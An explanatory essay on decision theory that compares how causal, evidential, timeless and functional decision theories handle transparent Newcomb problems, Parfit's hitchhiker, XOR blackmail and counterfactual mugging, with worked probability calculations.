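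The philosopher Gregory Kavka built a puzzle around this gap. *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) quotes his story, in which an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a certain toxin the next day. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day, with no lasting effects. You can keep the money without drinking, so someone who could form the intention and then abandon it would get the million without getting ill.

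But it isn't clear that anyone can do that. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* discusses the view that deliberation can produce an intention only from reasons for the act itself. Once the money is settled, you have no reason to drink the toxin, so deliberation can't lead you to intend to drink it. Parfit's traveller faces a similar problem. Several philosophers object that people can form an intention because having it would benefit them, and that doing so is sometimes rational. If they are right, and the driver detects only intentions, some agents who wouldn't pay could still get a ride.

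The hitchhiker case stays close to the transparent boxes because of a further assumption, that the agent in the desert knows what it will do in town. Arbital's version makes this explicit. The output of the agent's algorithm in town determines both whether it pays and its "helpless knowledge" in the desert of whether it will pay, which shows on its face. In effect, the agent makes the prediction and the driver reads it. The driver also asks whether the agent has really thought through what it will do, which makes it harder to get a ride by not thinking ahead.

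The agent's self-knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. If it foresees its own act correctly 90% of the time, and the driver reads its expectation correctly 99% of the time, she is right about the payment with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. This is well above the accuracy of about 50.03% beyond which paying is a better policy than refusing, as in the full-box problem. But if the agent's expectations had no connection with its later acts, the driver couldn't use them to predict the payment, and the agent would gain nothing from being one that pays.

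Under this assumption, the agent's influence over its intentions matters only in the desert. A CDT agent would bind itself there to pay if it could. If it arrives in town unbound, it still finds that paying has no good effects.

### Paying the driver and taking both boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two reasons why people judge the cases differently. The first is framing, since the box problem draws attention to the money the agent would leave behind and the hitchhiker problem to dying in the desert. The second is that the hitchhiker problem has moral overtones, because an agent that refuses to pay betrays someone who saved its life. They offer these as guesses, and conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

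Perhaps people think that the hitchhiker should pay to keep a promise or out of gratitude. In that case their judgement isn't about whether it is rational to give up money after a prediction. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent made the box-filler no promise, and leaving the $1,000 in A doesn't repay her, so they can take both boxes without inconsistency.

Moral concern can also change the formal problem if the agent shares it. If an agent would rather lose $1,000 than break its word, CDT and EDT both recommend paying. The agent can then honestly say in the desert that it will pay, and it gets its ride. The standard problem excludes this case by assuming that dollars measure everything the agent values. Arbital also excludes it in a note, which grants that the reader would pay out of honesty and asks whether an ideally selfish agent would survive.

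Readers may find it hard to set their honesty aside. One way to test how much it affects their judgment is to replace the driver with a driverless car that scans travellers' faces and carries only those who will shred $1,000 on arrival. The car has no interests, and nobody gains from the shredding, but the traveller's payoffs and the prediction are the same as before. If readers still think a rational passenger would shred the money, their intuition carries over to the transparent boxes. Those who would pay a rescuer but wouldn't shred the money were probably responding to the promise, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't use that response as evidence for one-boxing.

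### Gauthier on carrying out a plan

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that if a plan is worth adopting, it can be rational to carry it out even when the remaining steps only make the agent worse off. This is also an argument for paying, and it doesn't appeal to morality or to any dependence of the rescue on the payment.

Gauthier's example, adapted from Hume, has two farmers. The first farmer's crops ripen next week and the second's a week later. Each does better if they harvest together, but the second will help only if he expects help in return. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Once the second farmer has helped him, helping in return would only leave him worse off. If he always chooses whatever is best from that moment on, he knows that he won't help. He then can't sincerely say that he will, and both men harvest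 alone. Gauthier calls such a statement an "assurance" rather than a promise to keep moral considerations out of the example.

Gauthier concludes that this way of deliberating is at fault. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how the agent's life goes, including the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On this account, a rational agent chooses the best act compatible with its earlier commitment, provided that it ends up better off than if it had made no commitment. The hitchhiker meets this condition because it has $999,000 after paying, and would almost certainly have died without a credible assurance. Gauthier would also drink Kavka's toxin, and thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would".

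The proviso rules out honouring some commitments. Suppose a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour keeps helping, and the neighbour stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave the farmer worse off than if he had never made it, so he shouldn't. But Gauthier allows an agent to carry out a failed threat when doing so is part of a general policy that has left the agent better off overall.

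The main reply, from Parfit, is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines sharing a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by threatening to set off a bomb. Parfit protects himself by becoming a person who ignores threats, and this once saves his life. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so Parfit would lose only the coconut by giving in. If the past benefit made it rational to act on the disposition, he ought to keep the coconut and die, which he finds incredible.

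Parfit aims the example mainly at Gauthier's earlier claims about dispositions, but it also challenges the 1994 account of policies, since the agent in it is better off overall for having ignored threats. He concedes that the appeal to commitment is more attractive for promises. So the example shows that a past benefit isn't always enough to justify a present loss, but it leaves open whether the hitchhiker's assurance is a reason to pay.

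Gauthier and Parfit disagree more deeply about what makes an act rational. Gauthier contrasts acts with beliefs. A false belief is mistaken even if it is useful, but he thinks there is no similar standard for acts that is independent of good deliberation. If one way of deliberating serves the agent's aims best, he considers the acts it recommends rational. Parfit thinks this confuses the benefits of accepting a theory of rationality with evidence that the theory is correct. Once the agent is in town, Gauthier's test compares paying with having died in the desert, which is no longer an option. On the self-interest theory, the only relevant comparison is between paying and not paying.

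Even if Gauthier is right, his account doesn't carry over directly to the transparent boxes. It gives the hitchhiker, who gave an assurance, a reason to pay. But an agent that comes across a full box may never have heard of the predictor before. It then has no earlier plan to carry out, so Gauthier's account gives it no reason to leave the $1,000. An agent that relies on logical dependence needs no earlier plan in either case. In town, it reasons that if its algorithm's output there were "refuse", it would have died in the desert, and it can reason the same way about a full box.

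## How evidential agents choose after seeing the prediction

An EDT agent in front of a full box compares the expected payoff of each act, conditional on that act and everything it already knows. It isn't bound by an earlier plan, and it doesn't consider what depends on its decision function. Because it already knows what is in the box, it takes both boxes, whereas in the ordinary problem it takes only the opaque one.

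### Before and after looking

Suppose the predictor follows the full-box rule and is right 99% of the time. The agent always two-boxes when B is empty. It hasn't yet worked out what it would do with a full box, and thinks it 50% likely that it would one-box. Before looking, it assigns these probabilities:

| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would one-box on a full box | 0.495 (one-boxes) | 0.005 (two-boxes) |
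| Agent would two-box on a full box | 0.005 (two-boxes) | 0.495 (two-boxes) |

At this stage, the act is strong evidence about the contents. The agent one-boxes only in the top left cell, so if it learned that it would one-box, it could be certain that B was full. It two-boxes in the other three cells, which have a total probability of 0.505. Cells where B is full contribute only 0.005 to that total, so if the agent learned that it would two-box, it should think B was only about 1% likely to be full.

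Then the agent looks and sees a million dollars, which leaves only the left column. B is full in both of its cells, so the probability that B is full is 1 whichever act the agent conditions on:

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{one-box},\ \text{full}) = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{two-box},\ \text{full}) = \$1{,}001{,}000$$

The agent takes both boxes, even though seeing the full box should have made it 99% confident that it would one-box, since the top cell holds 0.495 of the remaining 0.5 probability. EDT doesn't tell an agent to do what it expects to do. An agent that had thought the problem through would have known from the start that it would two-box, and would have expected an empty box.

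One fact *screens off* a second from a third if, once we know the first, the second gives us no more information about the third. A smoke alarm is evidence of a fire, but someone who already sees the fire learns nothing more about it from the alarm. In the ordinary problem, the act is evidence about the prediction, which determines B's contents. When B is transparent, its contents reveal the prediction, so they screen off the act from the prediction.

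Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions that a case must meet to count as Newcomb's problem, and transparent boxes violate two of them. The first is that people facing the choice don't know the prediction. The second is that nothing they know changes how likely the prediction is to be correct, given the act they choose. In the ordinary problem, that probability is 99% for both acts. When an agent sees a full box under the full-box rule, it is 100% if the agent one-boxes and 0% if the agent two-boxes, because a full box means that the predictor expected one-boxing. So an EDT agent no longer uses the 99% that made one-boxing attractive.

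The predictor's rule also doesn't affect an EDT agent's choice. An agent that sees the million in B expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes, whichever rule the predictor followed. An agent that sees that B is empty also takes both, because it expects $1,000 from both boxes and nothing from B alone.

MacDermott and colleagues show the same thing with a graph. In the ordinary problem, the act is connected to the payoff directly, and also by a longer route:

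$$\text{act} \leftarrow \text{policy} \rightarrow \text{predictor's method} \rightarrow \text{prediction} \rightarrow \text{payoff}$$

An agent's act is evidence about its policy, which is evidence about how the predictor models the agent, and therefore about the payoff. The act causes neither the policy nor the predictor's model. Statisticians call this route from act to payoff a back-door path because, in a causal diagram, it begins with an arrow pointing into the act. An EDT agent one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem because of this path.

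Conditioning on a link in the middle of such a chain blocks it. In the transparent problem, the agent has seen the prediction, so the act can't be further evidence about anything beyond the prediction in the chain. The arrow from the prediction to the act opens a second back-door path, from the act through the prediction to the payoff, but observing the prediction blocks that path too. Only the direct arrow from act to payoff remains, and along it two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

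A CDT agent takes both boxes whether box B is transparent or opaque, because intervening on the act cuts the back-door paths.

### Acts with probability zero

EDT can evaluate two-boxing on a full box only if the agent gives that act a nonzero probability, because an agent can't condition on something it considers impossible. In Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of EDT, the agent leaves acts with zero probability out of the comparison.

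This can happen if the agent is certain that it will one-box on a full box. One-boxing is then the only act it considers, so it leaves the $1,000 and its belief turns out to be correct. An agent equally certain that it will two-box does so, and is also correct. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977 that extreme beliefs like these can make an EDT agent do anything. For example, an agent certain that it will pick up a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill picks up the $1 bill. So the fact that some EDT agents would leave the $1,000 doesn't count in EDT's favor.

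Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, rule out such cases by requiring the agent's model to give every available act a probability above zero. Even if the agent thinks it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of two-boxing, the expected payoff conditional on two-boxing is still $1,001,000, so it two-boxes.

But the agent's reason for thinking it might two-box can matter. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an EDT agent that almost always takes $1 when offered a choice between $1 and $100. It takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray hits its brain and reverses its choice, and then it needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Taking the $100 is therefore evidence of a net loss of $900, so the agent takes the $1. Similarly, if an agent facing a full box believes that it would two-box only after a cosmic ray, and that the check-up costs $2,000, it expects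 $999,000 from two-boxing and $1,000,000 from one-boxing. It therefore one-boxes, for a reason unrelated to the predictor.

A perfect predictor creates a zero of a different kind. Under the full-box rule, it rules out the combination "B is full and I two-box", however unsure the agent is about itself. If the agent drops two-boxing from the comparison, it one-boxes. The predictor foresees this and fills B, and the agent gets $1,000,000. Now let the predictor err with some small probability ε. The agent can condition on two-boxing again, so it two-boxes, and its expected payoff before looking is

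$$\varepsilon \times 1{,}001{,}000 + (1-\varepsilon) \times 1{,}000 \;=\; 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon$$

An evidential agent wins $1,001 on average if the predictor errs once in a million games, but $1,000,000 if it never errs. The winnings jump because two-boxing after seeing the million is impossible with a perfect predictor, and by convention the agent ignores impossible acts. We could instead define the value of two-boxing in this case as the limit of its values as the predictor's error rate approaches zero. Two-boxing would then be worth $1,001,000 even with a perfect predictor, and the agent would two-box.

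Perfect prediction has the same effect under the both-contents rule, where a full box is also impossible for an agent that would two-box on seeing it. It does not have this effect under the empty-box rule. Under that rule, a contrarian agent always finds B full and always two-boxes, so "full and two-box" is possible, and an EDT agent that sees a full box takes both.

In one formal treatment, EDT recommends one-boxing even with transparent boxes. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, represent decision problems as diagrams of random processes, with constraints that discard some of the possible outcomes. They then choose the act that, once observed, goes with the highest average payoff. For Newcomb's problem, the constraint is that the prediction matches the act, which leaves only outcomes where one-boxers find the box full and two-boxers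 find it empty. One-boxing therefore has the higher average payoff, "perhaps surprisingly", even when the agent can see the prediction.

This recipe conditions on the act and averages over what the agent might have seen, whereas an agent looking at a million dollars would fix the observation at "full". If we fixed it, the constraint would rule out two-boxing, as it does with a perfect predictor, and there would be no alternative to compare with one-boxing. The disagreement with MacDermott and colleagues is therefore about how to model the problem. It gives an EDT agent no new reason to leave the $1,000 once the agent has seen a full box and thinks the predictor could be wrong.

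### Paying not to look

An EDT agent one-boxes if it can't see into the opaque box and two-boxes if it can. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into this box before choosing. An EDT agent declines, because it knows that it would two-box after looking and that one-boxers usually find the million. A CDT agent is indifferent, because it two-boxes either way.

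Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe such a case, which they call Optional Newcomb. The experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. The agent then chooses one box or both. The predictor has already predicted whether the agent would pay and what it would choose, and has put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing.

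Suppose the predictor is right about the final choice 99% of the time. An EDT agent that doesn't pay to stay ignorant of the contents will learn them and two-box, so it expects $11,000. If it pays, it will one-box, so it expects $990,000 minus the fee. It would therefore pay up to $979,000.

The blindfold helps only if the predictor takes it into account. Under the full-box rule, the predictor considers what the agent would do on *seeing* B full. An EDT agent would two-box, so the predictor leaves B empty even if the agent later covers its eyes. The blindfold can help in Optional Newcomb because the predictor there forecasts the choice the agent will actually make, with or without the information.

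Binding itself would also help the agent under the full-box rule, because it changes what the agent would do with a full box. MacDermott and colleagues point out that EDT and CDT agents would both commit to one-boxing on a full box if they could, since this raises their expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,010. Everitt and colleagues consider a contract that costs $300,000 to sign and charges the agent $2,000 if it two-boxes. EDT agents don't need the contract in the ordinary problem, because they one-box anyway, but they do need it when the boxes are transparent. If the contract penalises two-boxing only on a full box, an EDT agent that signs it expects $690,010, still far more than $11,000.

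EDT and CDT agents differ in how late they would sign the contract. A CDT agent would sign only before the prediction, when signing can still influence the predictor. An EDT agent would also sign after the prediction, as long as it hadn't yet looked in box B and the predictor was good at foreseeing signatures, because signing would be good news about what is in the box. Neither agent would pay for the contract after seeing what is in the box.

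Critics find the blindfold embarrassing because economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for receiving free information. The reasoning is simple. Let x stand for what the agent might see and a for its act. Then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}(V \mid a, x) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}(V \mid a, x)$$

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each thing it might see, while on the right it has to pick one act for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks could still pick the same act every time.

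This argument assumes that P(x) is the same on both sides, but in Optional Newcomb it isn't. Box B is 1% likely to be full for an EDT agent that will look and 99% likely to be full for one that pays not to look. A defender of EDT can therefore say that, by its own evidential standard, the agent is paying $1 for a much better chance of a million dollars, rather than to stay ignorant about a box whose contents it takes as given, and agents that pay do end up richer.

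Yudkowsky and Soares would accept that agents who pay for the blindfold end up richer, but they object that the payment shouldn't be necessary. An agent could disregard information that it expects to hurt it when choosing. An updateful EDT agent can't do this, because it conditions on everything it has observed. (An updateless version of EDT would one-box on the full box without a blindfold.) Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, are less critical of it here. They think the case may be a problem for the theory, but they point out that the agent foresees making what it now considers a bad choice, and $1 is a small price for preventing that. Ideally the agent would keep the dollar and commit itself to one-boxing, but the case doesn't offer that option.

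More capable language models seem to view EDT more favourably. Oesterheld and colleagues first established this trend in 2025. Anthropic also found it in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, and Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) quote that finding in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

### XOR blackmail

With transparent boxes, seeing the money stops the agent's act from being evidence about it. An observation can also turn an act into evidence about something previously unrelated to it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced a case of this called Evidential Blackmail. In the original version, an artificial agent that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost the agent $150 million. Later writers call the case XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", which is true when exactly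 one of two statements is true.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell it with termites. An agent hears a rumour that its house has an infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, who is known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and also predicts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

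- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The predictor keeps to this rule and never errs. The agent receives the letter. Should it pay?

An EDT agent pays because it conditions on having the letter. The letter can be true only if the agent pays and there are no termites, or refuses and there are termites. Paying therefore means losing $1,000, and refusing means losing $1,000,000.

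The table shows what happens to agents with each policy.

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Agent would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Suppose one house in ten has termites. Among 100 agents that would pay, ten have termites and lose $1 million each, while the other 90 each get a letter and send $1,000. Their average loss is $100,900. Among 100 agents that would refuse, ten also have termites, and those ten get letters but send no money. Their average loss is $100,000. Refusing saves the group the $90,000 it would have sent the predictor, and no more of its houses have termites.

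Paying looks much better to an EDT agent even if the predictor is imperfect. If the prediction is right 99% of the time and one house in ten has termites, an agent that gets the letter has about a 0.1% chance of termites if it pays and about a 92% chance if it refuses.

In XOR blackmail, the agent's willingness to pay is unrelated to the termites until the letter arrives. The letter depends on both, and two independent causes often become correlated once we know about their common effect. If a car won't start and the battery turns out to be fine, an empty tank becomes more likely, even though the two are unrelated. In a graph, conditioning on a common effect opens a path that was closed, which is why the letter gives EDT a reason to sacrifice $1,000. Transparent boxes remove EDT's reason to make that sacrifice, because seeing the contents conditions on the middle of a chain and closes a path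 that was open.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent reasons that the house either has termites or doesn't, and paying wouldn't change that. The FDT agent reasons that responding differently to the letter would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether the house had termites. The two agents disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. If the house does have termites, the FDT agent says that the predictor wouldn't have sent the letter. The CDT agent says that it would still have had both the letter and the termites, which implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake.

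### Can EDT avoid paying?

The *tickle defence*, a standard defence of EDT, doesn't help here. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed it, generalising the reply to the smoking case to argue that once an agent has noticed the desires and beliefs that lead to its act, the act is no further evidence about their causes. But the letter links the termites to what the agent actually does on receiving it. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, an EDT agent with perfect knowledge of its own mind still pays.

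The other defence is Richard Jeffrey's idea of *ratification*, which requires an agent to choose an act that still looks best once the agent assumes it has decided on that act. Paying meets this requirement because an agent that has decided to pay still thinks that refusing would mean there are termites, so it has no reason to change its mind.

Only certainty that it won't pay changes an EDT agent's choice. If the agent gives paying a probability of zero, it can't consider paying, so it refuses. But someone would first have to work out that refusing is right and then convince the agent that it will refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher James Joyce for the objection that a theory needing such help can't be the correct account of rational choice.

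An evidentialist can instead defend paying. The agent has the letter and knows it is true. Everyone in that position who pays has a termite-free house, and everyone who refuses has termites. The average losses of $100,900 and $100,000 include people who never got a letter, and the agent knows it isn't one of them. A causal theorist who recommends refusing has to imagine a payment that leaves the termites in place, which the agent knows will not happen.

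This reply is consistent with what EDT says about a full box, where the agent also compares itself only with others who have the same evidence. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. But in each case the agent would have paid beforehand to stop itself from reasoning this way later. If one house in ten has termites, a binding commitment not to pay is worth up to $900 to an EDT agent that hasn't yet received a letter. So the evidentialist has to accept that new evidence can make it rational to do something the agent would earlier have paid to prevent, even though the agent foresaw that it might receive this evidence.

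Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports David Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning that agents who follow it arrange for good news instead of good outcomes. They don't think the ordinary Newcomb's problem supports this charge, since agents who follow FDT also one-box there, without managing the news. They also want a case without an exotic predictor, so they offer one called Torture.

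John's captors flip a fair coin in private. They will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light in his cell flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash will be red. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees red.

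If he doesn't pay, he should think he is 90% likely to be tortured. If he is someone who pays, he may have seen two reds, the second of which gave no evidence, or a green and then a red, which cancel out. His probability of torture is then between 50% and 90%. So an EDT agent that fears torture enough pays the dollar, although the coin landed long ago and paying doesn't affect what the captors will do.

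This calculation doesn't work under some theories of how to reason when unsure what time it is, because two red flashes look the same to John. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin that makes one flash bright and the other dim. John's probability of torture is then about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't.

Evidentialists like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, but in Torture the same argument also counts against EDT. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and they end up a dollar or two poorer. The only other difference is that they see more red lights, so each one is weaker evidence of torture. Their payment is therefore harder to defend than the $1 in Optional Newcomb, which at least changes a later choice.

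Earlier arguments that EDT agents do worse were easier for evidentialists to answer. In Frank Arntzenius's baseball case, where a predictor announces whether the agent will win its bets, EDT agents tend to lose money over time. Isaacs and Levinstein find it odd that the case involves a predictor of winning bets and that the argument works only in the long run. Ian Wells devised a case in which an EDT agent is guaranteed to end up poorer than a CDT agent. But the two agents have different beliefs about what they will do later, so they don't face quite the same problem.

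The philosopher Arif Ahmed, one of EDT's main defenders, would reserve "ostrich-like" for theories that tell people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because learning that one has taken it is no evidence that things are going well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but say their objection doesn't depend on the word, because John still pays for a signal that changes nothing he cares about. They accept that a ratification requirement would plausibly stop him from paying, but are sceptical of such requirements, partly because in some problems no available act meets them.

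## Whether logical dependence is enough for an agent that updates

EDT's reason for one-boxing disappears once the agent has seen the million. TDT also updates on what the agent sees, but it takes logical dependence into account, so it should show whether an agent can update and still leave the $1,000. Published accounts disagree about the answer.

According to Arbital, TDT one-boxes when it sees that the box is full. But MacDermott and colleagues find that what they call updateful FDT, which also combines updating with logical dependence, two-boxes. They conclude that FDT one-boxes here because it doesn't condition on its observations, not because of its unusual notion of causality.

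Both kinds of agent see a full box and treat the prediction as dependent on their own decision function. They disagree because they take the observation and the dependence into account in a different order, not because either has miscalculated.

### Holding the box fixed or recomputing it

Suppose your lawn is wet this morning, you know that the sprinkler ran overnight, and you want to know whether the lawn would be wet if the sprinkler had been off. You first estimate how likely it is that it rained, given everything you know. Then you picture the sprinkler off and work out the state of the lawn. If it probably didn't rain, the lawn would probably be dry. You can't answer the question by picturing the sprinkler off, keeping the lawn wet, and concluding that it must have rained, because you would be assuming that the lawn would still be wet. That reasoning does work for a neighbour's wet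 lawn if you know that his sprinkler was off.

Judea Pearl's standard method for counterfactuals works like the second answer and has three steps:

1. *Abduction:* use what you have observed to update your beliefs about background facts, such as the rain.
2. *Action:* intervene on the variable you are asking about, as CDT does on the act.
3. *Prediction:* recompute everything downstream of that variable, including things you have already observed.

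Updateful FDT treats the contents of box B as fixed once it has seen them. MacDermott and colleagues define it with the same formula as CDT, applied to a graph in which the prediction is downstream of the act. The agent first supposes an act, then considers only the worlds in which it sees what it has actually seen. B is full in all of them, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more. For a CDT agent, the order of these two steps doesn't matter, because nothing it has observed is downstream of its act.

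A TDT agent that sees what is in the box still recomputes the contents for each choice it considers. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky explains that an agent that already knows a consequence of its output should still work out what that consequence would have been under a different output. This is why a TDT agent pays in Parfit's hitchhiker. It knows that it was rescued, but when it considers refusing to pay, it recomputes whether it would have been rescued.

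An example from Gary Drescher shows why cutting the output off from its causes also matters. An agent chooses among numbered acts, each worth as much as its number. Having already worked out that act 7 is worth 7, it supposes that it chooses act 6. It knows that it always picks the most valuable act, so it infers that act 6 must be worth at least 7, which is false. A TDT agent avoids this mistake because it reasons only forward from its supposed output to the consequences, never back to the output's causes.

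The order also matters in XOR blackmail, the termite letter case. An agent that holds the letter fixed pays, for the same reason as an EDT agent, while one that recomputes the letter refuses, as an FDT agent does. MacDermott and colleagues say that updateful FDT and EDT "intuitively disagree" about this case, which is true if the agent recomputes the letter. But their formula, read literally, holds the letter fixed, as it does the box in the transparent problem. Their verdicts on updateful FDT in the two problems therefore seem to rely on different procedures.

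Their graph may explain why they hold the box fixed. To model updateful FDT, they reverse an arrow so that the act determines the decision rule. In the transparent problem, this creates a cycle: the act determines the rule, the rule determines the prediction, and the agent sees the result of the prediction before it acts. Intervening on the act breaks the cycle, so the formula still gives an answer. But abduction must come before the intervention, while the cycle is still there. TDT avoids the cycle by intervening on the output of a computation for a given input, here "B is full". The real box's contents can't change that output, so no arrow runs from the box to it.

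### What a full box reveals about the predictor

Neither Arbital nor Yudkowsky gives numbers for the recomputation, so the following calculation is new. It uses the full-box rule and treats the predictor's accuracy as the background fact.

Before looking, the agent is 99% sure that the predictor is right about it, whichever way its decision function turns out. It also gives some probability r to one-boxing on a full box. It can be unsure of this even if it knows its own code, because it hasn't finished deciding. B is full if the predictor was right about an agent that would one-box, or wrong about an agent that would two-box. So when the agent sees that B is full, its probability k that the predictor was right becomes

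$$k = \frac{0.99\,r}{0.99\,r + 0.01\,(1-r)}$$

That is the abduction step. The agent then supposes each output in turn and recomputes the box. If it would one-box, B is full if the predictor was right. If it would two-box, B is full if the predictor was wrong. Assuming that the agent would take both boxes if B were empty, the expected payoffs are:

- One-boxing: k × $1,000,000 + (1 − k) × $1,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − k) × $1,001,000 + k × $1,000

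| r, before looking | k, after seeing B full | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0% | $91,074 | **$910,836** |
| 1% | 50.0% | $500,500 | **$501,000** |
| 10% | 91.7% | **$916,750** | $84,333 |
| 50% | 99.0% | **$990,010** | $11,000 |
| 99% | 99.99% | **$999,898** | $1,102 |

One-boxing is better if k is above about 50.03%, which requires r to be above about 1.001%. An agent therefore leaves the $1,000 if it thinks there is at least a 2% chance that it would leave it.

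At r = 50%, a full box is no evidence about the predictor's accuracy, so the figures match those in the payoff table. At r = 1%, half of all full boxes are mistakes, as in the earlier example of 10,000 agents of whom only 100 would one-box. When r is below 1%, an agent who sees a full box should conclude that the predictor probably made a mistake. If it did, it would also have been wrong about a different output, so one-boxing would have meant an empty box.

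Either answer can therefore be self-confirming. An agent that expects to one-box takes a full box as a sign that the predictor was right about it, and one-boxes, while an agent that is sure it would two-box takes a full box as a sign that the predictor made a mistake, and two-boxes. Suppose a lifelong two-boxer gave herself a 0.5% chance of ever changing her mind. When she finds B full, she should think there is only about a 33% chance that the predictor was right about her. If she applies TDT in this way, she will take both boxes.

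Before the agent looks, one-boxing on a full box is clearly the better plan. But once an updating agent sees the full box, it chooses using its current beliefs about the predictor rather than its earlier ones, and its current beliefs may already count against one-boxing.

So Arbital's verdict is right for most agents, but it depends on an assumption about what the agent expected of itself. The assumption is weak if the predictor is good, because the threshold for r is roughly the predictor's error rate. With a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time, r needs to exceed only about 0.1%. If the predictor never errs, any r above zero is enough. An EDT agent considering two-boxing would then have to divide by zero, but this agent doesn't, because it never conditions on the impossible combination of a full box and two-boxing.

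The table's payoffs are strange figures for an agent to calculate while it looks at a million dollars. At r = 50%, the calculation values one-boxing at $990,010 and two-boxing at $11,000, but the agent can see that they would pay $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky objects that CDT's calculations make poor predictions, because someone who two-boxes in the ordinary problem still assigns B its base-rate chance of being full. He says that TDT predicts correctly, which may be true when B is opaque, but TDT's figures are also bad forecasts when B is transparent. A defender has to say that the agent is comparing what would have happened under each output, rather than forecasting its winnings.

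### Seeing an empty box under the empty-box rule

The same procedure gives a less comfortable result if the predictor follows the empty-box rule and the agent finds B empty. Now let r be the agent's prior probability of one-boxing on an *empty* box. An empty box means that the predictor was right about an agent that would two-box, or wrong about one that would one-box, so

$$k = \frac{0.99\,(1-r)}{0.99\,(1-r) + 0.01\,r}$$

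The recomputed B is full with probability k if the agent supposes that it would one-box on an empty box, and with probability 1 − k if it supposes that it would two-box. Under this rule, the agent does best to take both boxes when B is full, so the expected payoffs are k × $1,001,000 for one-boxing on an empty box and (1 − k) × $1,001,000 + k × $1,000 for two-boxing on it.

One-boxing is worth more than two-boxing only while r is below about 98.999%. An agent with r = 1% values one-boxing at $1,000,898 and two-boxing at $1,102, so it should leave the $1,000 in A and take only the empty box. But if it becomes sure that it will do this, two-boxing becomes worth more. At r = 99.9%, an empty box most likely means that the predictor made a mistake, and one-boxing is worth $90,254 against $910,836 for two-boxing.

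Whichever act the agent expects of itself, the other comes out better in the calculation. The two acts are equally good only at the threshold, where the agent has no reason to prefer either. Yet the contrarian policy is clearly the best plan before the agent looks, and an agent that updates and recomputes can't be relied on to carry it out.

The rules differ because the observation is different evidence about whether the predictor was right. Under the full-box rule, an agent that would one-box on a full box usually sees one when the predictor is right. Under the empty-box rule, an agent that would one-box on an empty box sees one only when the predictor is wrong. Updating therefore supports one-boxing under the full-box rule and undermines it under the empty-box rule, even though the prediction depends on the agent's decision function under both rules.

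### A coin that doesn't depend on the agent

In these calculations, the agent is never certain whether the predictor was right. *Counterfactual mugging*, a problem proposed by Vladimir Nesov, removes this uncertainty. A reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts the agent would have paid her $100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, she explains all this and asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

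A TDT agent refuses to pay. In the abduction step, it learns that the coin landed tails. It then supposes that it pays and recomputes whatever depends on its output. That includes the prediction but not the coin, and the prediction earns the agent nothing when the coin lands tails, so paying would only lose it $100. Holding every observation fixed gives the same result, so an updating agent refuses whether it updates before or after intervening.

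Before the flip, the same agent would have wanted to be the kind of agent that pays. With a perfect predictor, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. The agent would have spent up to $4,950 to commit itself to paying.

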